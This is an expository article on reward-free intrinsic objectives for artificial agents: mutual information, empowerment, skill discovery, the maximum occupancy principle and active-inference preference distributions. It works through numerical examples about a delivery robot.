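# Mutual information and preferences as objectives for agents without external reward

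## Rewards, preferences and mutual information

In information theory, mutual information measures how much information one variable gives about another. Researchers use it as an objective for artificial agents because it doesn't require anyone to score their behaviour. For example, an agent can choose actions that give high mutual information between what it will see and what it does not yet know. This objective does not distinguish useful knowledge from trivia, so many designs pair it with preferences, which describe which outcomes are better than others.

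### An agent and its world

At each step, a delivery robot in an office building receives an observation (a camera image, a battery reading) and chooses an action (go forward, turn, call the lift). The state, which may change after each action, is the full condition of the robot and building at that moment, including anything the camera misses, such as a lift stuck three floors up. The problem is a Markov decision process when the observation shows the whole state and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the observation shows only part of the state, the problem is partially observable, and the agent has to work with beliefs, which are probabilities over the states it might be in.

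A history is the record of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability after each history. (A fixed sequence of actions is a plan, though some of the literature also calls it a policy.) In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) write the probability of a history as a product with two factors per step, the environment's probability for the next observation and the policy's probability for the next action. The agent controls only the second factor, so it can change how likely each history is but cannot choose one.

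In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, the agent also receives a number at each step, the external reward, and looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. The reward defines the task and is the only feedback on the agent's progress. This feedback can be sparse. In FrozenLake, a standard test game, the agent crosses a grid of ice tiles, earning 10 for reaching the goal and losing 0.25 for stepping into a hole. On a 16-by-16 grid, it may wander for a long time before it receives a useful reward.

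*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) removed the reward from FrozenLake because real settings often have no critic to score each move. In other cases, a person knows what she wants from a robot but has never expressed it as a reward function, and perhaps could not.

An agent without an external reward needs an intrinsic objective, a quantity that it computes from its own experience and maximises. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as motivation that comes from the agent's own architecture instead of from learned links between action and reward. Mutual information is one of the main quantities used in such objectives.

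### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of x. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, or 0.693 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

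Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is never negative, and it equals zero only when P and Q are the same (*Entropy in Science of Science*, 2025). The order of P and Q matters, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. With P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.368 nats, and swapping them gives 0.511 nats.

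Mutual information then has two equivalent forms:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

In the first form, H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes mutual information as the average reduction of uncertainty about one variable due to knowledge of another. The second form is a divergence that compares the actual joint probabilities of X and Y with what they would be if X and Y were independent, so it is zero when they are. Swapping X and Y does not change the result.

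Back to the robot. The lift works today with probability one half, and a lamp beside the door indicates whether it works. The lamp is right 90% of the time in either case. The joint probabilities are:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Lift works | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Lift broken | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before looking, the robot's uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. After looking, whichever way the lamp reads, the robot gives 0.9 to one state and 0.1 to the other, and the entropy of that belief is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats. The difference is 0.368 nats. The second form gives the same answer: if lift and lamp were independent every cell would hold 0.25, and 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) is again 0.368. In bits this is 0.53, which matches the figure that MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives for the capacity of a channel that flips one bit in ten. (Capacity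 is the largest mutual information that a channel allows between what goes in and what comes out.)

The information gain from a single observation is the divergence from the agent's old belief to its new one, and mutual information is the average of those gains over the possible observations, weighted by their probability. Both readings in the lamp example yield the same gain, so the example doesn't show the effect of averaging. Suppose instead that the robot starts out 90% sure that the lift works. A lit lamp, which it will see 82% of the time, raises its confidence to about 99% and yields 0.066 nats. An unlit lamp lowers its confidence to 50% and yields 0.511 nats. The average is 0.146 nats, well under half of what the same lamp gave a robot that started at 50%. Information in this sense therefore depends on the receiver's beliefs as much as on the sensor. The unlit lamp is the more informative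 reading, but it leaves the robot less certain than before, because uncertainty has to fall only on average and not after every observation.

These formulas don't depend on what the values mean. A lamp that is right 90% of the time about the colour of a doormat on the fourth floor also gives 0.368 nats. If the lift should count for more than the doormat, the extra weight has to come from outside the formulas.

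### Two ways of writing a preference

The most basic form of preference is a ranking of one outcome over another. Bowling and colleagues rank whole histories, and also gambles over histories, because a policy usually produces a gamble. A classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that such a ranking has a utility function if it meets four conditions. A utility function assigns each history a number whose expected value orders gambles in the same way as the ranking. First, the ranking must cover every pair of gambles. Second, it must contain no cycles. Third, mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison must not change the result. Fourth, for any three options in order, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

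One can always define the reward for a step as the change in the history's utility, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, on how adding the same step to the front of two histories scales the difference in their utility, and prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step is then enough.

The other way of writing a preference is as a probability distribution over outcomes or states, in which higher probability means more preferred. This form comes mostly from active inference, a theory of action that writes an agent's goals as prior beliefs about what it will observe. The conversion from utility U is

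ln P(o) = βU(o) + constant

where o is an outcome, β is a positive scale factor, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) uses this form with reward in the place of utility.

If the robot's utility is 2 for a parcel on time, 1 for a late parcel and 0 for a lost one, then with β = 1 the preference distribution is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding five to every utility leaves the distribution unchanged, because the normalising constant absorbs it. Doubling every utility, which is the same as setting β = 2, sharpens the distribution to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. An agent that only maximises expected utility makes the same choices whether its utilities run from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 200. But when an objective adds log-preference to an amount of information, both in nats, β determines how much weight utility gets relative to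 information, so someone has to choose its value.

Maximising a preference also differs from matching it. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, whereas an agent that matches a distribution, as *Active inference* (2019) explains, visits outcomes in proportion to their probability under its preferences. For the robot at β = 1, matching would mean delivering parcels late about a quarter of the time, even if it could deliver every one punctually. This is because delivering everything on time leaves a divergence of 0.408 nats between the robot's outcomes and its preference distribution. Perfect matching reduces this divergence to zero but lowers expected utility from 2 to about 1.58. Raising β shrinks the gap between maximising and matching, and in the limit only the reward-maximising outcomes keep any probability.

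So the log formula translates between the two theories' notations, but it doesn't make the theories identical. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), which connects microeconomics to active inference, finds that the two theories produce the same agent when the state is fully visible. When states are hidden, their objectives can differ. In that case, the two preference distributions agree at β = 1 only if utility is linear or if active inference allows each agent its own utility function. The paper expresses doubt that active inference's physicalist outlook can accommodate individual utility functions.

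Neither notation specifies where the preferences come from. A designer usually has to write down the preference distribution beforehand because, according to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), active inference agents in general cannot learn what they should do.

### Exploration and exploitation

An agent exploits when it acts on what it already knows to get what it prefers, and explores when it acts to find out more. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) ties exploration to what an agent learns through interaction, including what it learns about interactions it never performs. This excludes some behaviour that looks exploratory, such as watching a display of fresh random digits generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent could watch forever without seeing the same sequence twice and still learn nothing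 about which world it is in. Random action also differs from exploration as Sajid and colleagues use the term, because exploration in their sense depends on what the agent does not know.

A simple calculation shows why a good agent needs both. The robot has ten deliveries to make. The stairs always earn 0.6 points per delivery. The lift, which has no lamp this time, earns 1 point per delivery if it works and 0 if it is broken. It is equally likely to be working or broken, and its state stays the same all day. Taking the stairs ten times earns 6 points. Trying the lift first and then keeping the better option earns 10 points if the lift works and 5.4 if it doesn't, an average of 7.7. The first lift trip has a lower expected score than the stairs (0.5 against 0.6), but its result lets the robot choose the better option for the other nine deliveries, which more than makes up the difference on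 average.

A robot that takes the stairs all day is over-exploiting, which means it repeats familiar states or actions when trying others would teach it more or serve it better. These two criteria can conflict. With one delivery left, trying the lift would still teach the robot 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair coin, but it would score a tenth of a point less on average, with no later delivery to make up the loss. Taking the stairs is then over-exploitation if the criterion is learning, but not if it is points. An agent without an external reward can't observe the points, but an evaluator may still count them, and that score is the agent's task performance.

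### Three ways information and preferences meet

The phrase "mutual information about preferences" has no standard definition. Papers that combine the two ideas may measure mutual information between very different variables, and new combinations keep appearing. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) decomposes a joint mutual information and arrives at a training loss with two parts. One part fits a model's responses to preference data on several weighted objectives, and the other encourages exploration. For agents without an external reward, three arrangements matter most, and they differ in who holds the preferences and in what the agent is uncertain about.

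In the simplest arrangement, a designer gives the agent a fixed preference distribution, so the agent has no preferences to learn. It scores each plan by adding the information it expects to gain about hidden states to the expected log-probability of the outcomes under that distribution. Expected free energy, the planning score in active inference, is this sum with the sign reversed. Suppose that stopping to read the lamp would make the parcel late. At β = 1, stopping lowers the log-preference by 1 nat and gains 0.368 nats of information, so on these two terms alone the robot should not stop, whereas at β = 0.3 it should.

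The agent can also learn its preferences from its own experience. The preference distribution then has unknown parameters, which the agent estimates from the states or outcomes it encounters. The agent of Sajid and colleagues updates its preferences after each episode and acts on the new ones in the next, so its preferences and its behaviour shape each other. Sajid and colleagues note that such preferences may clash with objective goals, and they give kleptomania as an example. It is hard to say in what sense the agent would be wrong, though, because there is no outside fact about its preferences for it to get wrong.

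When the preferences belong to someone else, there is a fact about them for the agent to learn. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals from goals that a designer holds and wants the agent to pursue, which the agent may not know. The relevant mutual information is then between the other person's preference parameters and something the agent can observe, such as that person's choices or answers to questions. An agent that seeks this information picks the questions or situations that should reveal the most about those preferences.

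*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) uses this quantity to measure how well an observer can infer preferences from behaviour. In its example, a person likes either apples or bananas. If the two are equally likely beforehand and she picks the fruit she likes nine times out of ten, one choice carries 0.368 nats about her taste, calculated in the same way as for the lift and the lamp. The figure depends heavily on what she knows. If she is still learning, her first round of behaviour in the example carries no information about her preference. Her later choices are informative because, once she has seen what her first action brought her, she either repeats it or switches.

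## Mutual-information objectives that need no reward

All three of those arrangements contain an information term. An agent can also use such a term as its objective without any preferences, and its behaviour then depends on which two variables the term relates. The table lists five pairs that researchers have used. S is the present state, S′ a later state, A an action or a plan, O an observation, Θ whatever the agent doesn't know about how its world works, and Z a label for a skill.

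| Objective | Formula | What it rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive information | I({S,A};S′) | Varied but predictable change | A robot tours four floors in a fixed order |
| Information gain | I(Θ;O) | Observations that change beliefs | It tries a lift of unknown reliability |
| Empowerment | max I(A;S′) | Having many dependable options | It waits in the hall, not in a cupboard |
| Skill discovery | I(Z;S) | Behaviours that are easy to tell apart | It learns four routines that end in four different rooms |
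| MUSIC | I(own state; surroundings) | Making other things move along with the agent | A gripper lifts a block |

### Predictive information

The simplest version takes the information between the present state and the next one:

I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

H(S′) is large when the agent passes through many states about equally often. The score subtracts H(S′|S), which is small when the present state makes the next one easy to predict. Suppose the delivery robot serves four floors. If it never leaves its charger, both entropies are zero and so is the score. If it picks a floor at random each time, H(S′) is 2 bits, but the present floor doesn't help predict the next, so H(S′|S) is also 2 bits and the score is again zero. If it cycles through the floors in a fixed order, H(S′) is still 2 bits but H(S′|S) is zero, so the score is the full 2 bits. The score is therefore high only when the agent's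 states are both varied and predictable.

Predictive information measures how well the past predicts the future, so it can stay high even when the agent has stopped learning. The robot has nothing left to learn from the fixed tour after one lap, but every later lap still scores 2 bits.

In *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Still and Precup use I({S,A};S′), the information that the current state and action together carry about the next state. Their full objective adds the expected external reward, weighted by α, and subtracts λ times the information that actions carry about states, which penalizes complicated policies. Setting α to zero removes the reward. They suggest tying α to a robot's battery level, so that reward counts for more when power is low.

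The policy that maximises this objective favours actions with a large divergence D(p(S′|s,a)‖p(S′)), which measures how much the likely results of one action differ from the average results of everything the agent does. Boltzmann exploration, a standard method, chooses actions at random with a bias towards the more valuable ones, so it stops exploring when the designer reduces the randomness to zero. In Still and Precup's scheme, the divergence term remains even then, so a fully deterministic agent still has a reason to explore.

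Their test case is a world with two states and two actions, stay and switch. In the reliable state both actions always work. In the unreliable state the next state is a coin toss whatever the agent does. An agent that settles in the reliable state for good scores zero, because nothing varies. The best long-run policy stays there with probability 3/4 at each step, which puts the agent in the reliable state two-thirds of the time. Its score is 0.918 bits of variety minus 0.333 bits of noise, or 0.585 bits. (Still and Precup print 5/4 bits, which must be a slip, since a variable with two values cannot carry more than one bit.)

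They also claim that I(S;S′), which leaves out the action, would make the agent stay in the reliable state forever. This is doubtful, because in the long run staying scores zero, while leaving at every opportunity scores 0.25 bits. Their wider point still holds. With I(S;S′), the best agent uses only one of its two actions in the reliable state, because mixing them would make the next state harder to predict from the present one. When the action counts as part of the past, the agent can vary its actions without that penalty.

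### Information gain

An agent that maximises information gain picks the action whose result it expects to change its beliefs the most:

I(Θ;O|a) = H(Θ) − H(Θ|O,a)

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) lists this idea among the standard intrinsic rewards, under the names "missing information" and "Bayesian surprise". Θ might be a building's layout, or the probability that each action leads to each state.

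Suppose that a lift works on some fraction of trips, that its failures are independent, and that the robot at first considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected information gain is 0.193 nats for the first trip, but only 0.022 nats for another trip after ten successes and ten failures. The robot is equally unsure of the outcome in both cases, since the odds are even and the entropy is 0.693 nats. Before the first trip, a good part of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the lift works, which the robot can learn by taking trips. After twenty trips, nearly all of it comes from the lift's own randomness, which remains however many more trips the robot takes.

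So information gain fades as the agent learns, and the agent moves on. The fixed tour of four floors provides no information gain once the robot knows it. However, the agent has to represent what it doesn't know, which predictive information does not require. It also has to look ahead, since the most informative place may be several uninformative steps away. Still and Precup cite unpublished work by Little and Sommer, who compared several measures of information gain and found that the choice of measure affected learning much less than whether the agent added up the gains over time.

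Θ can also stand for the current hidden state of the world, such as whether the lift is working. Expected free energy uses this version.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. It is the largest mutual information that an agent can create between its actions and a later state or observation:

E(s) = max I(A;S′|s)

Here A is a plan of fixed length (the horizon), and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the possible plans. Each state s has its own value, and the agent heads for states with high values. Kiefer identifies two ingredients: the variety of outcomes the agent can reach and its control over which one occurs.

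When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results that the agent's actions can produce (*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, 2014). For example, an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid, with a horizon of one step, has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the open, because the four moves lead to four different cells. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so there are three possible results (two neighbouring cells and the corner itself) and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

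A cell beside a single wall still has 2 bits, because bumping into the wall is a fourth distinct result. If the agent can also do nothing, the open cell rises to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, while the wall and the corner stay the same. An agent with a one-step horizon therefore prefers open floor to the wall only if it has a "do nothing" action, which a designer might not expect to matter.

The corner also shows why the definition contains a maximum. If the agent picks its four moves with equal probability, it stays put half the time, and the mutual information is only 1.5 bits. It reaches 1.585 bits by picking each working move with probability 1/3 and each blocked move with probability 1/6, which makes the three results equally likely. Noise lowers empowerment, and where moves have purely random effects, empowerment is zero no matter how many cells the agent visits.

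Mohamed and Rezende tested agents with a horizon of five steps that saw only the pixels of their small worlds. Empowerment peaked in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two rooms. It was low around a fixed box and high around a box that the agent could push. In a world with a locked door, it peaked around the key until the agent picked it up, and then close to the door. When lava was spreading through a maze, the agent preserved its future options by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor. This behaviour looks like sensible preparation for a task, although nobody had given the agent one.

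However, empowerment does not reward learning, because an agent can have many options and already know all of them. It also doesn't account for anything beyond its horizon, so an agent maximizing it may walk to the middle of a room and stay there.

Klyubin and colleagues scored plans that the agent cannot revise while carrying them out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead measures a person's empowerment. Because people watch what happens as they act, it lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. This matters in noisy worlds, where a robot that notices its wheels have slipped can correct its next move, and so has more control over where it ends up than a robot following a fixed plan.

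Salge and colleagues conjectured that empowerment helps with a broad range of later goals. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove part of this in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. In worlds with a finite number of states, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later, as long as the possible rewards favour no direction over another. Without that condition, an agent in a highly empowered state may be unable to adapt at all.

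The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds. An agent that can place itself at any of a thousand distinguishable points within one millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes smoothly over several metres, all thousand points give almost the same reward.

### Skill discovery

A skill is a policy with a label. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a label z at random and follows the policy with that label. The objective is I(Z;S), the mutual information between the label and the visited states, so the agent scores higher when its skill is easier to identify from the states alone.

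In practice, a learned classifier called the discriminator predicts the skill label from the state. The agent's reward in state s is ln q(z|s) − ln p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25, so the reward is zero when the discriminator also gives the true label a probability of 0.25. If it gives the true label 0.9, the reward is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a well-known method by Eysenbach and colleagues, adds H(A|S,Z) to the objective to keep each skill's actions as random as possible.

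Skill discovery and empowerment are closely related, and papers sometimes confuse them. Ji and colleagues separate the two using the example of a hiker on a mountain. Potential empowerment is the control the hiker could exert from a given spot, so maximising it means climbing to the summit, where all the trails meet, and staying there. Effective empowerment is the control she does exert, and maximising it means walking down a different trail for each skill. Skill-discovery methods maximise effective empowerment. Potential empowerment at a spot is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from there.

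Trivial differences between skills raise I(Z;S) as much as useful ones. In *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021) used DIAYN to train a simulated robot arm beside an object it could pick up. The arm mostly pushed or flicked the object and rarely lifted it. They explain that the discriminator only requires skills to differ, and that the arm can't learn any skill with the object until it happens to touch it.

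### MUSIC: the agent and its surroundings

Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative, MUSIC, which splits the state into the agent's own part and its surroundings, and maximises the mutual information between them. For the robot arm, these are the positions of the gripper and the object. The agent gets no reward for moving the gripper while the object stays still. In one episode they plotted, the reward peaked as the arm quickly lifted a cube, and was close to zero before contact and while the gripper held the cube still.

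With no external reward, the arm learned to push objects, slide them and pick them up. In a navigation test where a robot car had to reach a ball, agents trained only on MUSIC averaged a task score of 63%, against 29.5% for empowerment. When Zhao and colleagues added MUSIC to the external reward in three arm tasks, success rose from 12% to 95% for pushing, from 4% to 50% for picking up and placing, and from 20% to 29% for sliding. An agent with VIME, an information-gain bonus, scored about 5% in a test where MUSIC reached 51%.

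These gains are large, but the designer's choice of variables may account for some of them. A designer who defines the object's position as "the surroundings" tells the agent which part of the world to affect, which is much of the information a reward would provide. Zhao and colleagues say that MUSIC suits tasks that depend on controlling a specific part of the state, and that other cases need a way to divide the state automatically.

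Because mutual information is symmetric, a gripper scores as well by following an object that someone else moves as by moving the object. Zhao and colleagues prove that the score equals the mutual information between the agent's actions and its surroundings when the agent's own state is a smooth, invertible function of its action. MUSIC then measures the same information as empowerment, but without taking the maximum over action probabilities.

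### Estimating information in large worlds

Counting results works only in small worlds without noise. With noise, the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the maximum by going through the plans and states. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 plans, and ten steps make nearly ten million. A state that is a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image can take 2⁴⁰⁰ values.

Mohamed and Rezende avoid the enumeration by maximising a lower bound:

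I(A;S′|s) ≥ H(A) + E[ln q(A|s,S′)]

Here E is an average over the agent's experience, and q is a neural network that predicts the actions taken between a given start and end state. If q gave the true probabilities, the two sides would be equal. Any other q assigns the actions a lower log-probability on average, which lowers the right-hand side, so the estimate is never too high. The error is the average divergence of the true probabilities from q's.

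Suppose that the agent is in the corner of the grid and picks its four moves with equal probability, so that H(A) is 2 bits. An untrained predictor that gives every move a probability of 1/4 yields a bound of zero. A perfect predictor gives the correct move a probability of 1 when the agent has changed cell, and gives each of the two blocked moves a probability of 1/2 when the agent has stayed put. Its average log loss is half a bit, so the bound is 1.5 bits, which is the exact value of the mutual information. If the predictor instead gives one of the blocked moves a probability of 90% and the other 10% when the agent has stayed put, the bound is only 1.13 bits.

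Training alternates between two steps. The first fits the predictor to recorded experience by raising the probability it gives to the actions the agent took. The second adjusts the probabilities of the plans in favour of those the predictor can identify. In the corner, with a perfect predictor, each working move gets a weight of 1 and each blocked move a weight of ½. The weights add up to 3, so the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the empowerment is the logarithm of the sum, log₂ 3. Mohamed and Rezende train a second network to output this logarithm directly, and they constrain the entropy of the actions because the maximisation can otherwise diverge in continuous problems.

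The method needs only examples of transitions, not their probabilities, so the agent can learn from experience without a world model. In worlds of up to 400 states, where the exact calculation is still possible, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values. Mohamed and Rezende report figures for only one of these worlds, where the estimates and exact values had a correlation of 1.00. This check is impossible in the large worlds for which they designed the method, so a low estimate there may mean either that the agent has few options or that the predictor is poor.

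*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) describes a second bound that relies on predicting the later state from the action, rather than the reverse.

MUSIC uses another kind of lower bound. A network T receives real pairs of gripper and object positions, taken from the same moment, and shuffled pairs. The estimate is the average of T over the real pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over the shuffled ones. Training increases this difference, so T learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If the two positions were independent, the shuffled pairs would look like the real ones and the estimate could not rise above zero, apart from sampling error. Zhao and colleagues also built MUSIC with a variational bound of Mohamed and Rezende's type and found almost the same success rates, 94.9% against 94.8% for pushing and 49% against 50% for picking up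 and placing. The choice of estimator seems to have mattered far less in these tests than the choice of variables.

Information gain poses a different problem, because the unknown Θ may be the millions of weights in a neural network. A common approximation is to train an ensemble, several world models that learn from the same experience but start from different random weights. Each model serves as one guess at Θ, and their disagreement stands in for the information gain:

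disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If one of two models gives a door a 90% chance of being open and the other gives it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, and the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Opening the door would show which model is better. If both models say 50%, the disagreement is zero, and the agent treats the door as noise. When the models predict continuous quantities, designers often use the variance between the predictions instead. The disagreement among five equally weighted models cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats, however little they have learned. Because all the models learn from the same data, they can make the same mistake, and the agent then has no reason to explore where they are wrong.

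### The maximum occupancy principle

Every mutual information above is an entropy minus a penalty for whatever remains unpredictable. The maximum occupancy principle keeps the entropy and drops the penalty. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act so as to spread themselves over as many future paths of actions and states as they can. The value of a state is

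V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

where α and β are the weights for varied actions and for varied results, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

Such an agent has a reason to stay alive even though the formula has no term for survival. With nine actions available and α = 1, it receives ln 9 = 2.20 nats per step by choosing uniformly at random, while a dead agent receives nothing more. So it wanders when it has plenty of energy and heads straight for food when its energy runs low. This works only if the formula uses plain entropy. If it used the divergence from a uniformly random policy instead, a state with nine actions would have no more value than a state with one.

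Occupancy and mutual-information objectives differ most clearly in noisy environments. In a room where the agent's moves have random effects, empowerment falls to zero. An occupancy agent with β = 0 neither seeks nor avoids the noise itself, while one with a positive β seeks it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built such a room and found that agents with a larger β spent more time in it, although far-sighted agents spent less because they could not reliably reach food from there. A negative β penalises noise, and Kiefer points out that the objective then approximates empowerment.

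Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the principle with empowerment and with the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, in which agents act to stay in expected states. The first of their two simulated worlds was a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each, where moving used energy. The occupancy agent entered all four rooms. The empowerment agent, with a horizon of five steps, went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The free-energy agent, which minimised the divergence of future states from a target distribution, also kept to a small part of the grid.

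The second world was a cart with a pole hinged on top, and an episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side across much of the permitted range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing, while the other two agents kept it nearly upright. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that their version of the free-energy agent has a deterministic best policy, apart from ties, and that in a deterministic world it behaves like an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz's shorter 2023 workshop paper, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, describes the same pattern.

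The researchers who proposed the occupancy principle ran this comparison and judged the agents by variety of behaviour, which the principle maximises, so it would have been surprising if another objective had won. The tests show that maximising empowerment can lead to a narrow routine, but they don't show which agent learned more or would cope better with a new task.

Kiefer adds two objections to the set-up. First, the agents could see the whole state, so the free-energy agent had nothing hidden to learn, and the part of its objective that deals with uncertain observations had no effect. Second, β was zero by default, so the experiments mostly tested the entropy of actions alone. A fuller version of active inference also maximises the entropy of the agent's policies, which would reduce the contrast.

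Kiefer's deeper objection is that the occupancy agent stays alive in the simulation only because the designer has already divided the world into an agent with actions and everything else. The simulation gives a dead agent zero entropy for the rest of time, but a physical body that breaks down and disperses ends up in a state of higher entropy. An agent that sought entropy of any kind should therefore favor death.

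## Preferences as a probability distribution inside the objective

None of these objectives distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Active inference does, using a preference distribution P(o). In this section, a designer fixes P(o) in advance, although an agent can also learn it.

### The score of a plan

Before acting, the agent uses its world model to forecast the results of each plan. The forecast, Q, gives probabilities to the hidden states that the plan might lead to and to the observations that might follow. The score of the plan is

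−G = E[ln P(o)] + I(S;O)

where E is the average over the forecast. G is the expected free energy, and the best plan has the lowest G. The mutual information is between the hidden state after the plan and the observation that the agent will make there.

P and Q are easy to confuse. A robot may forecast that a parcel will be late (Q) and still prefer it to be on time (P). In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues warn that some papers write P(o) for both the preferences and the probability the agent's model gives to an observation.

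If the agent likes all outcomes equally, the preference term is the same for every plan and, as Kiefer notes, the agent maximises only the mutual information. If the agent already knows which state each plan leads to, the mutual information is zero and the agent chooses a plan by its preferences alone.

A second form of the score comes from expanding the mutual information as H(O) − H(O|S). Here H(O) measures how varied the forecast observations are, and H(O|S) is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. This gives

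−G = E[ln P(o)] + H(O) − H(O|S)

The first two terms add up to minus the divergence of the forecast outcomes from the preferred ones, so

−G = −D(Q(o)‖P(o)) − H(O|S)

The divergence is called the risk. Under this form of the objective, the agent looks for plans whose outcomes occur in the proportions it prefers, and it avoids states that can each produce many different observations.

### Two rooms

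Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. Room A always gives outcome 1, and the agent learns nothing there. Room B is equally likely to be good, giving outcome 1, or bad, giving outcome 2, so a single visit reveals which it is. The preference distribution assigns probability p to outcome 1 and 1 − p to outcome 2.

| | E[ln P(o)] | I(S;O) | −G |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, room A | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |
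| p = 0.6, room B | −0.714 | 0.693 | −0.020 |
| p = 0.9, room A | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| p = 0.9, room B | −1.204 | 0.693 | −0.511 |

The agent enters B when p is 0.6 and A when p is 0.9. Choosing B over A gains ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information and loses ½ ln[p/(1−p)] nats of expected log-preference. The gain and loss are equal when p/(1−p) is 4, so the agent enters B only if p is below 0.8.

The risk form gives the same scores. Neither room has any ambiguity, because the state of the room fixes the outcome. At p = 0.6, the divergence from the preferences is 0.511 for a certain outcome 1 and only 0.020 for an even chance of both outcomes.

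At p = 0.6, the agent gives up 0.203 nats of log-preference for information that cannot help it get outcome 1, since room B at best provides what room A already guarantees. If room B never changes, the agent does this only once, because one visit leaves nothing to learn. If someone resets room B at random before every visit, the agent goes back each time and gets its less preferred outcome half the time.

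A designer can prevent this by raising the scale factor β, which converts utility into log-preference. Multiplying every utility by 3.5 raises p from 0.6 to 0.805, and the agent then stays in room A. However, it would stay there even if the information were useful after the last step it plans for.

### When the different forms agree

Champion and colleagues prove that the information form and the risk form are equal for any preference distribution. The proof assumes that a single forecast supplies all the probabilities in Q, that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that observations depend on the plan only through the state. Large agents usually approximate the Bayesian update, so the two forms can give different values for the same plan.

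Many papers use a third form, which replaces the risk over observations with a risk over states, D(Q(s)‖P(s)). The designer specifies preferences over states, and the preferences over observations follow from how likely each state is to produce each observation. Champion and colleagues show that this form is an upper bound on G. They add that minimising the bound also minimises G, but a plan that does better on the bound can do worse on G.

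For example, suppose that the delivery robot's camera shows the same grey wall in its charging bay and in a cupboard, and a window in the hall. Its preference distribution over places is 0.55 for the bay, 0.05 for the cupboard and 0.40 for the hall, so its preference distribution over observations is 0.60 for the wall and 0.40 for the window. Suppose also that it can reach only the cupboard or the hall. The ambiguity is zero for both, so the choice depends only on risk. If the robot minimises risk over states, it goes to the hall, where the risk is 0.916, compared with 2.996 for the cupboard. If it minimises risk over observations, it goes to the cupboard, where the risk is 0.511, compared with 0.916 for the hall.

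The versions agree when each state produces its own observation, which no other state produces. Otherwise, a designer who wants preferences over both states and observations can't choose the two independently. An example from Champion and colleagues has two states and two observations. The first observation appears 60% of the time in one state and 40% of the time in the other, so any preference over states implies a preference for the first observation between 0.4 and 0.6. No preference over states can produce a value of 0.8, and solving the equations for it gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1 for the two states. This problem doesn't affect agents that use only one kind of preference, as most do.

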